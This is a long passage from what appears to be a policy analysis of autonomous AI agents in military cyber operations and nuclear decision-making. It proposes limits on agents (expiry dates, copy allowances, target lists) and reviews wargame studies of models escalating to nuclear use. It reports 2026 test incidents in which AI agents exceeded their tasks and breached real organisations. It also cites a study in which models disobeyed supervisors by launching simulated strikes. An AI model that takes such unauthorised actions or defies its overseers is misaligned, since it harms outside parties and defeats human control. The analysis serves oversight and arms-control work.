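Limiting how many times each copy can spread does little to restrict the total. If every copy makes three more, there are 88,573 copies after ten rounds. Stuxnet's limit of three infections per drive was weak for this reason, although the worm spread less regularly than in this example and also moved through local networks.

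NotPetya did far more damage. On 27 June 2017 it spread from a tampered update for Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their data. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, and put its losses at up to $300 million. A White House estimate put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, but nothing in the program confined the damage to Ukraine, and even the Russian oil company Rosneft reported an attack that day.

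Engineers could take both programs apart and work out what they would do on a given machine. They can't do this reliably with an agent that chooses its own route, so an agent needs firmer limits than Stuxnet had.

### What a safe state could mean for software

Under AMAGF, an agent can enter a safe state by returning to base, holding position or powering down. A software agent has no base to return to. If it holds its position in an enemy network, the enemy may find and study it, and if it powers down while protecting a service, the service may fail.

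Two cases can test the alternatives. In the first, an agent has entered an enemy air-defence network to disable a radar's control computer for one night, and it loses contact with its operator. In the second, an agent is protecting a military hospital during an attack by adjusting the filters on the hospital's network traffic every few seconds, and it has to stop.

| Measure | Agent in the air-defence network loses contact | Agent protecting the hospital stops |
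|---|---|---|
| Halt all actions | Works only if silence triggers the halt | Filters stay as they were, and may admit the attack or shut out doctors |
| Withdraw credentials | Little effect, because the enemy controls the accounts | Works, but can lock out the hospital if it shares the agent's credentials |
| Expiry date | Works if the clock is reliable | Dangerous if the date falls during an attack |
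| Limits on targets and spread | Work if built in before launch | No harm to the service, though an attacker may escape beyond the limits |
| Record for clean-up | May never reach the operator | Helps staff restore settings |

*Halting* works badly in the first case because the agent can't receive an order to stop. Its designers could make it stop after a set period without contact, but a covert agent is out of contact most of the time, so a short period would end the mission almost immediately and a long one would give little protection. AMAGF's rule for missed checkpoints has the same problem.

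That rule limits the agent to reversible actions, so it also depends on the agent knowing which actions are reversible. The owner can recover deleted data only from a backup, and an intruder may not know whether one exists. Maersk rebuilt a crucial part of its network from a copy in Ghana that survived because a power cut had disconnected the machine holding it. An agent should therefore treat deletion on a foreign network as permanent.

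*Credentials* are the passwords and keys that give a program access. On its own network, an armed force can issue an agent credentials that last ten minutes and renew automatically as long as monitoring software finds nothing wrong. If the monitoring fails, the agent loses access within ten minutes, even if no one notices the failure. The hospital's systems need separate credentials so that they keep working when the agent loses access.

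An *expiry date* is the simplest safeguard on the agent in the air-defence network. If the operation is for one night, the agent should stop working the next morning, whether or not anyone can reach it. At the hospital, an agent nearing its expiry should hand over to a simpler filter with fixed rules. Someone must decide in advance whether that filter lets doubtful traffic in or keeps it out. Staff should also rehearse the switch, because if they have never turned the agent off, they don't know whether the hospital can function without it.

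*Limits on targets* should specify machines, or at least a network segment that analysts have examined. To limit spread, the first agent can receive a copying allowance that it divides with its copies. An agent allowed 20 copies has 19 left after making one, and it shares those 19 with the new copy. However they divide the allowance, the total never exceeds 20, and the agents don't need to communicate to stay within it. This addresses the weakness in Stuxnet's design, and it would suit ECHOTRIBBLE, which in one planned scenario copies itself from a laptop to an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows computer.

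As with armed drones, ordinary code rather than the language model should enforce these limits, here the target list, the allowance and the expiry date. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) explains that language models cannot reliably separate commands from other text they read. It cites a 2025 study that defeated 12 published defences against manipulation through such text, with success rates above 90%. Planted text could not override a rule held in ordinary code, although an enemy could still tamper with that code on a captured machine.

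A *record for clean-up* lists every machine the agent entered and every change it made. Under the Army's plan, agents should erase themselves when they finish, which makes it harder to keep such a record. Erasing an agent does not restart a pump that it switched off, and without a record nobody may know which pump it was. The agent could send a brief record before it erases itself, at some risk of detection. If it can't, a short list of permitted targets would at least narrow the commander's search.

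A safe state requires more than one measure. Before launching an agent on a foreign network, planners should at least name its targets, set a fixed limit on the number of copies, and give it an early expiry date. An agent on its own side's network needs short-lived credentials and a tested replacement for any service it performs. If planners can't meet these requirements, they should use a tool that a person operates directly.

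### What agents can do now

Agents already carry out much of the work in real attacks. Just Security describes a campaign, disclosed in November 2025, in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state targeted roughly 30 organisations and used Anthropic's coding agent for 80 to 90% of the operation. A year later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to numerous incidents involving tools that automate attacks with language models, but gave no total, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. CISA said the tools let attackers reach more organisations faster, without changing their basic methods.

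Dotterrer and colleagues, at the US Army's Cyber Institute, doubted that agents could yet run long operations against sophisticated enemies. That judgement may already be too cautious, because it relied partly on tests of models that developers have since surpassed. Their concern about whether agents perform consistently has held up better. Attackers who can try a thousand organisations need to succeed only occasionally, but a military operation may get one attempt, and a failed attempt can expose the operation.

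### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent evaluation group, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. OpenAI had authorised a cyber test, but not an attack on another company. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

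Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters.

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

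AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. But some agents went beyond their task even when they had the instructions they needed.

Judging by the counts, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included an unauthorised action, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Most of the unauthorised actions were part of one sustained effort, and later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left behind.

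The filters were off during the incident, and a military that wants an agent to attack networks would probably have to remove or weaken the same filters. The test is therefore closer to offensive military use than to the public's use of a chatbot. It gives good reason to think that a capable agent without filters can exceed its task, even when nobody asks it to.

It is much weaker evidence about how often a military agent would do so. A well-run operation would set explicit limits, restrict the agent's connections and monitor its work, but a military agent would also face an enemy trying to mislead it, which these agents did not. AISI also can't yet say when the agents understood that they were affecting real people. Eubank says none of his command's agents have strayed so far, according to The Vanguard USA. Those agents are closely supervised, however, so their record can't be used to predict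 what would happen with the minimal oversight planned for ECHOTRIBBLE.

The incidents also suggest giving priority to monitoring and limits on outside connections. The unauthorised activity in the AISI test lasted from 25 to 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert that revealed it, but they had no monitoring designed to detect such activity as it happened. Restricting outside connections to an approved list would have stopped most of the harmful attempts before they began.

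### What the law requires

Humanitarian law applies to cyber operations in armed conflict, but its main rules on targeting depend on what counts as an "attack". The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by legal experts that does not bind states, counts operations reasonably expected to injure people or damage objects as attacks. States disagree about whether an operation that only stops a system from working or deletes data is also an attack. On a narrow reading, an agent that erased a city's property records might not have carried out an attack.

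Where the rules do apply, someone must estimate the expected harm to civilians before launch, which is impossible if the agent will later choose its targets from machines nobody has examined. Limits on targets are therefore necessary for a lawful decision as well as for a safe state. Dotterrer and colleagues suggest that agents might sometimes comply better than people under stress. That may be true of well-defined checks, such as whether a machine is on a protected list, but an agent can't warn of harm to a clinic if it has no information showing that the clinic is connected.

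Outside armed conflict, the United Nations Charter forbids the use of force, and customary law forbids coercive intervention in another state's affairs. Most cyber operations fall below both thresholds. France holds that breaking into its systems may violate its sovereignty, while Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. International law has no general ban on espionage.

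The UN's eleven voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour, which an expert group set out in 2015, partly fill this gap. Under one, states should not conduct or knowingly support activity that breaches their legal obligations and intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure. Another protects the teams that respond to cyber emergencies.

Agents expose a weakness in the first of these norms. If an agent disables a water utility on its way to a military target, the state that launched it can say it did not intend the damage. A norm for agents should cover damage the state could have foreseen, and a state that launches an agent able to choose its own targets should expect some of them to be civilian.

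### A gap in the American rules

Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomous weapons in the US military, does not apply to cyber agents. The Department of Defense made an exception for cyber capabilities in 2012 and a similar one in the 2023 text, which excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* (2012) linked the original exception to the military's wish to respond quickly to computer threats. Speed may justify lighter rules for defence, but the exception also covers planned attacks, for which commanders may have weeks to prepare.

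Other rules fill part of the gap. The military services review the legality of cyber capabilities they intend to use as weapons, and federal law requires the secretary of defense to notify Congress within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. A 2018 presidential memorandum, NSPM-13, reportedly let the president delegate authority for such operations to the secretary. Its text is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether it set conditions for autonomy.

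These rules determine who may order an operation and whether a capability can be lawful. They do not publicly specify how much human judgement is required once an agent is running, or call for the realistic tests that Directive 3000.09 requires for an autonomous drone. Dotterrer and colleagues found that recent executive orders encouraged the use of AI in cybersecurity without creating new policies or authorities for its use in cyber operations. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles come closer to setting such requirements, since they call for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. However, the Government Accountability Office's survey suggests that projects don't always follow them.

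Removing the cyber exception from the directive would help, but it would still leave out important users. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive does not cover the CIA. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* reports that President Trump also created a programme in August 2026 that lets vetted companies spy on and disrupt criminals' networks under government supervision. The same minimum limits should apply to military units, intelligence agencies and contractors, because damage to a hospital's network is just as harmful whichever of them launched the agent.

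### Do defenders need machine speed?

Military leaders argue that defenders will lose if they wait for people. In ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*, Lt. Gen. Thomas Hensley, the head of Air Forces Cyber, says that agents compress months or years of preparation into "minutes and seconds" and that defences must move as fast. *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) reports that US Cyber Command asked for $138 million for AI in cyber operations in the 2027 financial year, up from $5 million the year before. The command's budget documents also cite the need to respond faster than people can.

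The NotPetya attack supports the case for letting defensive agents act without waiting for human approval. It reportedly brought down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds, less time than a duty officer would need to read an alert and telephone someone. An agent that disconnected the first infected machines could have saved most of the others.

Some delays come from gathering evidence rather than waiting for approval. A vice president at the security company Elastic told MeriTalk that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection, and that two-thirds of security centres lose a full day each week combining data from separate tools. Elastic sells products in this market, but if its figures are roughly right, agents could save a lot of time by assembling the evidence and leaving the decision to a person. CISA's main advice was to reduce exposure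 to the internet, improve detection, and prepare and rehearse a response, which includes naming the people authorised to contain an attack.

Fast action is also harmful when the agent is wrong. The Army's monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90%, according to an official cited by The Vanguard USA. The figure is hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms. Suppose a system finds 90% of infected machines and wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones. On a network of 100,000 machines with 100 infected, it would flag 90 infected machines and 999 healthy ones. An agent that disconnected them all would cut off about 11 healthy machines for every infected one. An attacker who understood this could fake signs of infection to make the agent shut down the headquarters.

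These errors are tolerable if the machines are ordinary laptops and the agent reconnects them after a few minutes unless a person extends the block, but not if the agent wipes the machines or disconnects a hospital. The need for speed is therefore a good argument for letting agents take brief, reversible steps on their own side's network against machines that a person has listed beforehand, but a weak one for letting them delete data or shut down essential services without approval.

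Speed is an even weaker argument for striking back. The US promised in its March 2026 cyber strategy to use agents to "securely scale network defense and disruption", Just Security reports, but blocking an intruder is a different task from attacking the apparent source. Attackers often work through other people's computers, and OpenAI needed a week to work out that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Once an agent has blocked an attack on the network it defends, a commander usually has time to find out who was behind it. An agent's authority to defend a network should therefore end at the network's edge, and following an attacker further should require the same human decision as any other foreign operation.

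## Why forbid AI agents to decide on the use of nuclear weapons?

Armed forces can't recall a ballistic missile after launch, whereas they can order a drone home or restore a server from a backup. Sahoo's standards for intelligence, conventional and cyber operations try to keep an agent under control, but the nuclear standard excludes the agent from the decision. An agent decides on nuclear use if its output leads to a launch without a person having the chance to refuse.

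### The premises of a ban

An AI agent's mistaken decision to launch a nuclear weapon would cause enormous and permanent harm. The Hiroshima bomb killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of 1945, and many modern warheads are several times as powerful. The state under attack would probably retaliate, so a single launch could start a nuclear war.

Testers can show a targeting system thousands of real tanks, but no state has ever launched nuclear weapons at a nuclear-armed opponent. Developers would therefore have to train and test an agent for nuclear decisions on exercises, simulations and past false alarms.

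Because real attacks are so rare, even a very accurate warning system would mostly produce false alarms.

Adversaries can also feed the system false data. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, lists poisoned training data and cyberattacks among the dangers in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). A third country or an armed group might fake an attack to provoke a war between two others. An enemy would normally want to hide its attack, but it might cause false alarms for weeks so that its opponent learned to ignore the real one. Error rates from quiet years would not predict how the system performed against deliberate deception.

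Finally, there would be little chance to correct an agent's mistake. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and the other side might respond before anyone could explain that the launch was a mistake. In other domains, developers can study an agent's first serious failure and fix the next version.

These premises don't justify a ban on their own, because a person would face the same rare events, false data and irreversible consequences. The argument holds only if people also contribute something that an agent can't, or if waiting for them does little harm.

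### How often would an alarm be real?

Suppose, for illustration, that a system checks for an attack every ten minutes and that an attack occurs in one of every million of these periods. The system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 periods without an attack. Over 100 million periods, it would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

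In general, if p is the chance of an attack in one period, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

P(attack given an alarm) = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

| False-alarm rate | Average time between false alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 weeks | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 years | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 19 years | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1,900 years | 99% |

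Even if false alarms were cut tenfold, an agent that launched at every alarm would still be wrong 91% of the time. The assumed rate of attack, one every 19 years, is also far higher than history suggests. At a tenth of that rate, the share of alarms that are real would fall from the 9% in the table to 1%.

If the chance of an attack in the next ten minutes rose to one in 1,000 during a crisis, alarms from the least accurate system in the table would be real about 91% of the time, and it would be reasonable to take them more seriously. But a crisis can also produce more false alarms, because forces are moving, exercises look like preparations for an attack, and hackers are active. An agent that raised its estimate of danger without allowing for the extra false alarms could mistake a computer fault for an attack.

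A second sensor helps if it is independent. If the agent acted only when two independent sensors of the least accurate kind both raised an alarm, the alarm would be real 99% of the time. But if one in 100 false alarms had a cause that affected both sensors, such as a fault in a computer that processes both feeds, the alarm would be real only about 50% of the time. AI that combines many feeds could create such shared causes. Kimball quotes a warning from Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, that such combined pictures "may create false confidence" among leaders making nuclear decisions.

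### What people did in 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado, and at other US command posts, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not on board. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, found that none had detected a launch, and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false. Software that simulated an attack for tests or training had got into the live warning system.

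On 26 September 1983, Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. Tensions were high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Petrov reported a malfunction because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He later said he had been far from certain. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missile exhaust.

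In both cases, people used information from outside the alarm. The American officers checked separate sensors, while Petrov considered what an attack would be meant to achieve and distrusted his equipment. Software could apply some of the same checks. A programmer could easily write a rule that an attack with fewer than ten missiles is not a first strike, though an enemy who learned of the rule could evade it by launching nine. It is harder to program an agent to discount its sensor readings for a reason its designers never considered, such as sunlight reflecting off clouds.

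These incidents can't prove that people are reliable. People caused the 1979 alarm by letting test software into a live system. Another officer in Petrov's place might have passed the warning on, although his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond. The cases are also a biased sample, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war would probably have left nobody able to study it. The sample is also tiny. Even if people had dismissed five out of five serious false alarms, that record would be statistically compatible with a 45% chance of a wrong launch each time. The incidents are better evidence for independent sensors, and for time to consult them, than for human judgement itself.

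### How language models behave in simulated crises

Language models have no record in real nuclear crises, so researchers have tested them in simulated ones. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight imaginary countries, all controlled by the same model, interacted for 14 turns. On each turn, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Each of five models was run ten times in each of three scenarios. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose a nuclear attack, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat chose one in 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm chose one in about 7% of its actions. These models are now obsolete, but the difference between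 the two versions of GPT-4 suggests that this training has a large effect.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models in a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

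The actions came from a 30-step escalation ladder, running from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear moves had a 5 to 15% chance of an accident that pushed the action one to three steps up the ladder, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached or passed the step for a limited nuclear strike. The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels in its 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself.

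| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Limited nuclear strike or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. After one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

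The 95% figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. The ladder places threats to destroy cities above limited strikes, so a side that jumped straight to such a threat would apparently count as having crossed the lower threshold too. All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and the accident rule pushed its action to the top, once by three steps. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, focuses on how Payne designed and interpreted this rule.

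Some press coverage made the results sound worse than they were. The game generated unintended escalation at random, but in TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs reports that it occurred in 86% of the games because the models went further than their own reasoning justified. A commentary in War on the Rocks notes that Payne's paper has more careful caveats than most of the headlines.

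### Did the games cause the escalation?

Payne's scoring rewarded escalation. The more forceful side gained territory, so a side that made a concession normally lost territory unless its opponent conceded even more. The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the models read that failing to act first meant certain destruction and that success required "decisive nuclear action", so a model that used nuclear weapons in this scenario was following its briefing.

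However, the rules did not make escalation inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about alliances, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in all 40 turns. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a limited strike in 17% of games without a scenario deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so the time limit may not explain the whole difference. Still, a test without deadlines would have made GPT-5.2 look much safer than it was in the games that had them.

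In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) at first got a different result. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states through a border crisis and staged nuclear demonstrations, but avoided war. League and Dawson had expected more escalation based on earlier studies, so they raised the stakes, partly by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for use on or near a battlefield.

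*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows how much a model's decision to launch can depend on the wording of the prompt. Nine models advised an imaginary country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons. Launching meant certain victory without retaliation, and the prompt did not mention civilians. In the least justified case, where the country was already winning easily, GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English runs and Claude Opus 4.6 launched in none.

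Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs of this case and in none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to write out all reasoning in English, the rate rose to 93%. When the added instruction was to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. The added instruction contained no military information, and a decision about nuclear weapons should not depend on it. These rates don't predict what would happen in a real crisis, because Touchent designed the game so that launching always won.

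*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026), a study by CSIS and the company Scale AI, is the broadest test so far. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Each model answered every question five times, with the answer options shuffled each time. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were much more common. Between 8% (ERNIE 4.5) and 23% (GLM-4.7) of a model's answers involved a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

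The models look far more restrained here than in Payne's game, partly because the two results measure different things. A game in which either side can cross a line on any of dozens of turns will record more crossings than a single question. The highest average rate of choosing nuclear use in the benchmark was 1.9%. A model with that chance at each decision would have about an even chance of choosing nuclear use at least once in 36 independent decisions.

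The benchmark also shows that the same model often changes its answer when asked the same question again. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model chose both nuclear and non-nuclear options at least once. The average rate of nuclear threats and use was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that differences between countries may reflect real differences in strategy, but strategy can't explain why a model gives different answers to the same question.

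Consistency alone would not make a model safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models tested in the escalation scenarios, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

Together, these experiments are weak evidence that language models naturally prefer nuclear war, but fairly strong evidence that their choices depend on the model, scoring, deadline and wording. This is a serious problem for certifying an agent to make nuclear decisions, because an agent that performs well under one set of instructions may not do so under another.

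### Would people do better?

No published experiment compares people with current models in the same nuclear crisis. The closest comparison is a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which national-security experts and language models played through a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen and colleagues say only that the models' responses can be more aggressive, and note that the game had no nuclear options.

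Rivera and colleagues report that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious than the models they tested. They suggest that the models may have learned from writing on international relations that covers escalation more than de-escalation, but they did not test this. Another possible explanation, suggested by the nuclear-policy scholar Tong Zhao in a quote reported by Jacobs, is that AI models may not understand the stakes as people do.

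NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an exercise on defending the Arctic in which human players faced an AI adversary modelled on Russia. The AI put the players under sustained pressure, but it tended to behave more rationally than a real government might and made too little allowance for leaders' psychology and political upheaval. If that is typical, a model's predictions about an enemy leader may be least reliable when the leader is frightened or desperate.

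People's restraint may be weaker than these comparisons suggest. In a 2017 survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, most Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to save 20,000 US soldiers. Kimball notes that the world is already vulnerable to irrational behaviour by the few leaders who can order a launch. Payne adds that only 80 years of experience support the belief that leaders will always hold back, and that people may have been lucky.

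The case for a ban is stronger if it doesn't assume that people are wiser than AI agents. People decide more slowly, which is valuable when the first warning of an attack is usually wrong. They can also disagree with one another, and an officer can refuse an order, whereas copies of one agent are likely to share the same blind spot.

### The case for automated retaliation

Nuclear deterrence depends on an enemy believing that the other side will strike back. If the enemy thinks it can destroy an opponent's leaders and weapons first, in a *disarming strike*, the threat of retaliation deters it much less. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that this danger was growing for the United States. New Russian and Chinese weapons, such as hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles, could leave a president too little time to learn of an attack, choose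 a response and transmit the order. They suggested an AI system that would detect an attack and direct a response that leaders had chosen in advance, so that an enemy could not prevent retaliation by killing the president quickly.

Their argument has some support. Payne cites a 2025 study by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, which found that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. An enemy may doubt that a leader would order millions of deaths after deterrence has failed, but can't hope that a machine will hesitate. Jacobs quotes James Johnson, a security researcher at the University of Aberdeen, as saying that AI may strengthen deterrence by making threats look more credible.

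The Soviet Union built a similar system called Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand, which entered service in the mid-1980s. According to former Soviet officials, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. It would check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as shock waves and radiation, and for contact with the high command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the command, authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could launch rockets that transmitted firing orders to the surviving missiles. The Soviets reportedly considered a fully automatic version but did not adopt it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service.

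Perimeter may even have made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who is confident of being able to retaliate after an attack has less reason to fire at the first warning and can wait for proof. This is the best argument for automated retaliation, because it makes the risk of false alarms a reason to automate.

However, the benefit came from features that don't require an AI agent to decide. Perimeter waited for explosions, which are much harder to misidentify than a flash on a satellite image. By most accounts, it also left the last step to people. A country can get the same reassurance from protected communications, airborne command posts and a clear line of succession. Giving more officers the authority to launch carries the risk that one will misuse it, but officers can at least ask why the capital has stopped communicating.

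Lowther and McGiffin's concern about speed is also less compelling for a country with missile submarines. US missile submarines are hard to find at sea and can retaliate hours or days after an attack, so the president doesn't have to decide within minutes to preserve the ability to respond. A country with a small arsenal at known sites has a stronger reason to automate, and AI could strengthen that reason. Kimball warns that better tracking of mobile launchers and submarines may make governments less confident that their weapons would survive. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law already provides for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers its command system, although it doesn't say whether people or machines would carry out the strike. Even for such a country, making its weapons harder to find would address the problem without adding the risk of a mistaken launch.

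Automated retaliation can deter only enemies who know about it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system can have done little to deter an attack during the Cold War. If a government announces such a system, its opponents may believe the threat but also fear a malfunction, which might tempt them to strike first in a crisis. In Payne's games, nuclear threats usually provoked further escalation, but this is weak evidence about human leaders because the scoring favoured the side that escalated.

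The earlier illustration allows a rough comparison of the wars that automated retaliation would prevent and those it would start by mistake. Suppose it halved the rate of deliberate attack, from one in a million ten-minute periods to one in two million. It would prevent one attack about every 38 years. If the system launched on warning alone and had one false alarm in 100,000 periods, it would start a war by mistake about every two years. Assuming that both kinds of war are equally bad, it could have no more than one false alarm in two million periods to break even. If deliberate attacks are rarer than assumed here, the limit is even stricter. A system that waits for nuclear explosions would do much better in this comparison, but it would not need to decide within seconds.

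### Could AI improve warning and give leaders more time?

Military commanders make a more modest case for AI. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which commands American nuclear forces, as saying in 2024 that advanced AI and data analysis "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". By March 2026, his successor described AI as integral to the command's work with large data streams.

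If software sorts sensor data in one minute instead of six, leaders have five more minutes to think. It might also recognise sunlight on clouds, match a supposed attack to a training exercise, or flag that radar has detected nothing, which would have helped in 1979 and 1983. If it prevented nine out of ten false alarms like those in the table, leaders would face far fewer unnecessary emergencies.

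These are good reasons to use AI in warning, which a ban on letting agents decide does not rule out. But governments may not give the extra minutes to decision-makers. Kimball argues that faster processing encourages a faster pace of operations, which can weaken human oversight. He also worries in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that commanders under pressure will overlook responses missing from an algorithm's list of options. Zhao expects the temptation to rely on AI to be greatest when time is short.

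Better warning systems could also make leaders trust them too much, a form of automation bias already seen with other systems. If false alarms became ten times rarer, officers would get less practice in recognising them, yet 91% of the alarms in the illustration would still be false. Commanders would have to make up for the lost practice with exercises, and tell leaders what share of alarms are real as well as what share of attacks the system detects.

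### Would a more reliable system change the answer?

The false-alarm argument weakens as systems improve. If the system in the illustration gave one false alarm per 100 million periods, 99% of its alarms would be real, and an objection based only on frequent mistakes would be much weaker. The evidence from wargames will also go out of date. Developers have already replaced the models in Payne's study, and later ones may be steadier.

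It is difficult to show that a system is this reliable. To be 95% confident that false alarms occur no more than once in 100 million ten-minute periods, testers would need to observe about 300 million periods, or some 5,700 years, without a false alarm. Simulations can run faster than real time, but they include only the problems their designers thought of. Testing for false alarms also would not show how an agent behaves when it receives a real alarm in a real war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. It describes a 2025 study of 12 models in which models sometimes disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes.

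If AI makes an alarm 99% reliable, a president who receives it can also make a better decision. Anyone who argues for handing the decision to an agent has to show that the agent decides better than a person helped by AI, and that the improvement is worth losing a person's chance to refuse. The agent's speed adds little where retaliation can wait.

Reliability also depends on what the other side does. If two countries automate their responses, each system may react correctly to the other's preparations and still contribute to a war that neither government wants. Jacobs reports Johnson's warning that AI agents could amplify one another's reactions. Neither country could test for this alone, because it would need access to the other's system and its current settings.

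Nobody has verified human reliability over 5,700 years either, so the same standard would also rule out people. This is a good reason to reduce the number of situations in which anyone must decide quickly. But nuclear forces already involve human decisions, and adding an agent that can launch weapons without a human decision creates another way for a war to start. The burden of proof should therefore fall on those who want to add it.

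The ban would be hardest to defend for a country whose weapons could not survive a first strike, whose leaders might all die in it, and whose automatic system responded only to confirmed nuclear explosions. Requiring a human decision might leave that country unable to retaliate, which would weaken its deterrent. Even then, a fixed mechanism with a few physical sensors would be easier to test than an agent that interprets the situation and chooses its own steps, so the case against using an agent is stronger than the case against automation in general.

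## Which nuclear tasks would a ban cover, and what have states promised?

A launch order comes at the end of a long process. Sensors detect something, officers judge what it is, and planners have already worked out which targets each response would hit. An agent could do all of this without deciding to launch. A *narrow ban* would only stop agents from making the launch decision. A *broad ban* would also stop them from acting alone in any task that could settle the leader's choice beforehand or change its result afterwards.

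### Seven tasks, from launch to repair

The table assumes that nobody checks the agent's work before it takes effect.

| Task | What an agent could do | Influence on the leader's choice | Narrow ban | Broad ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
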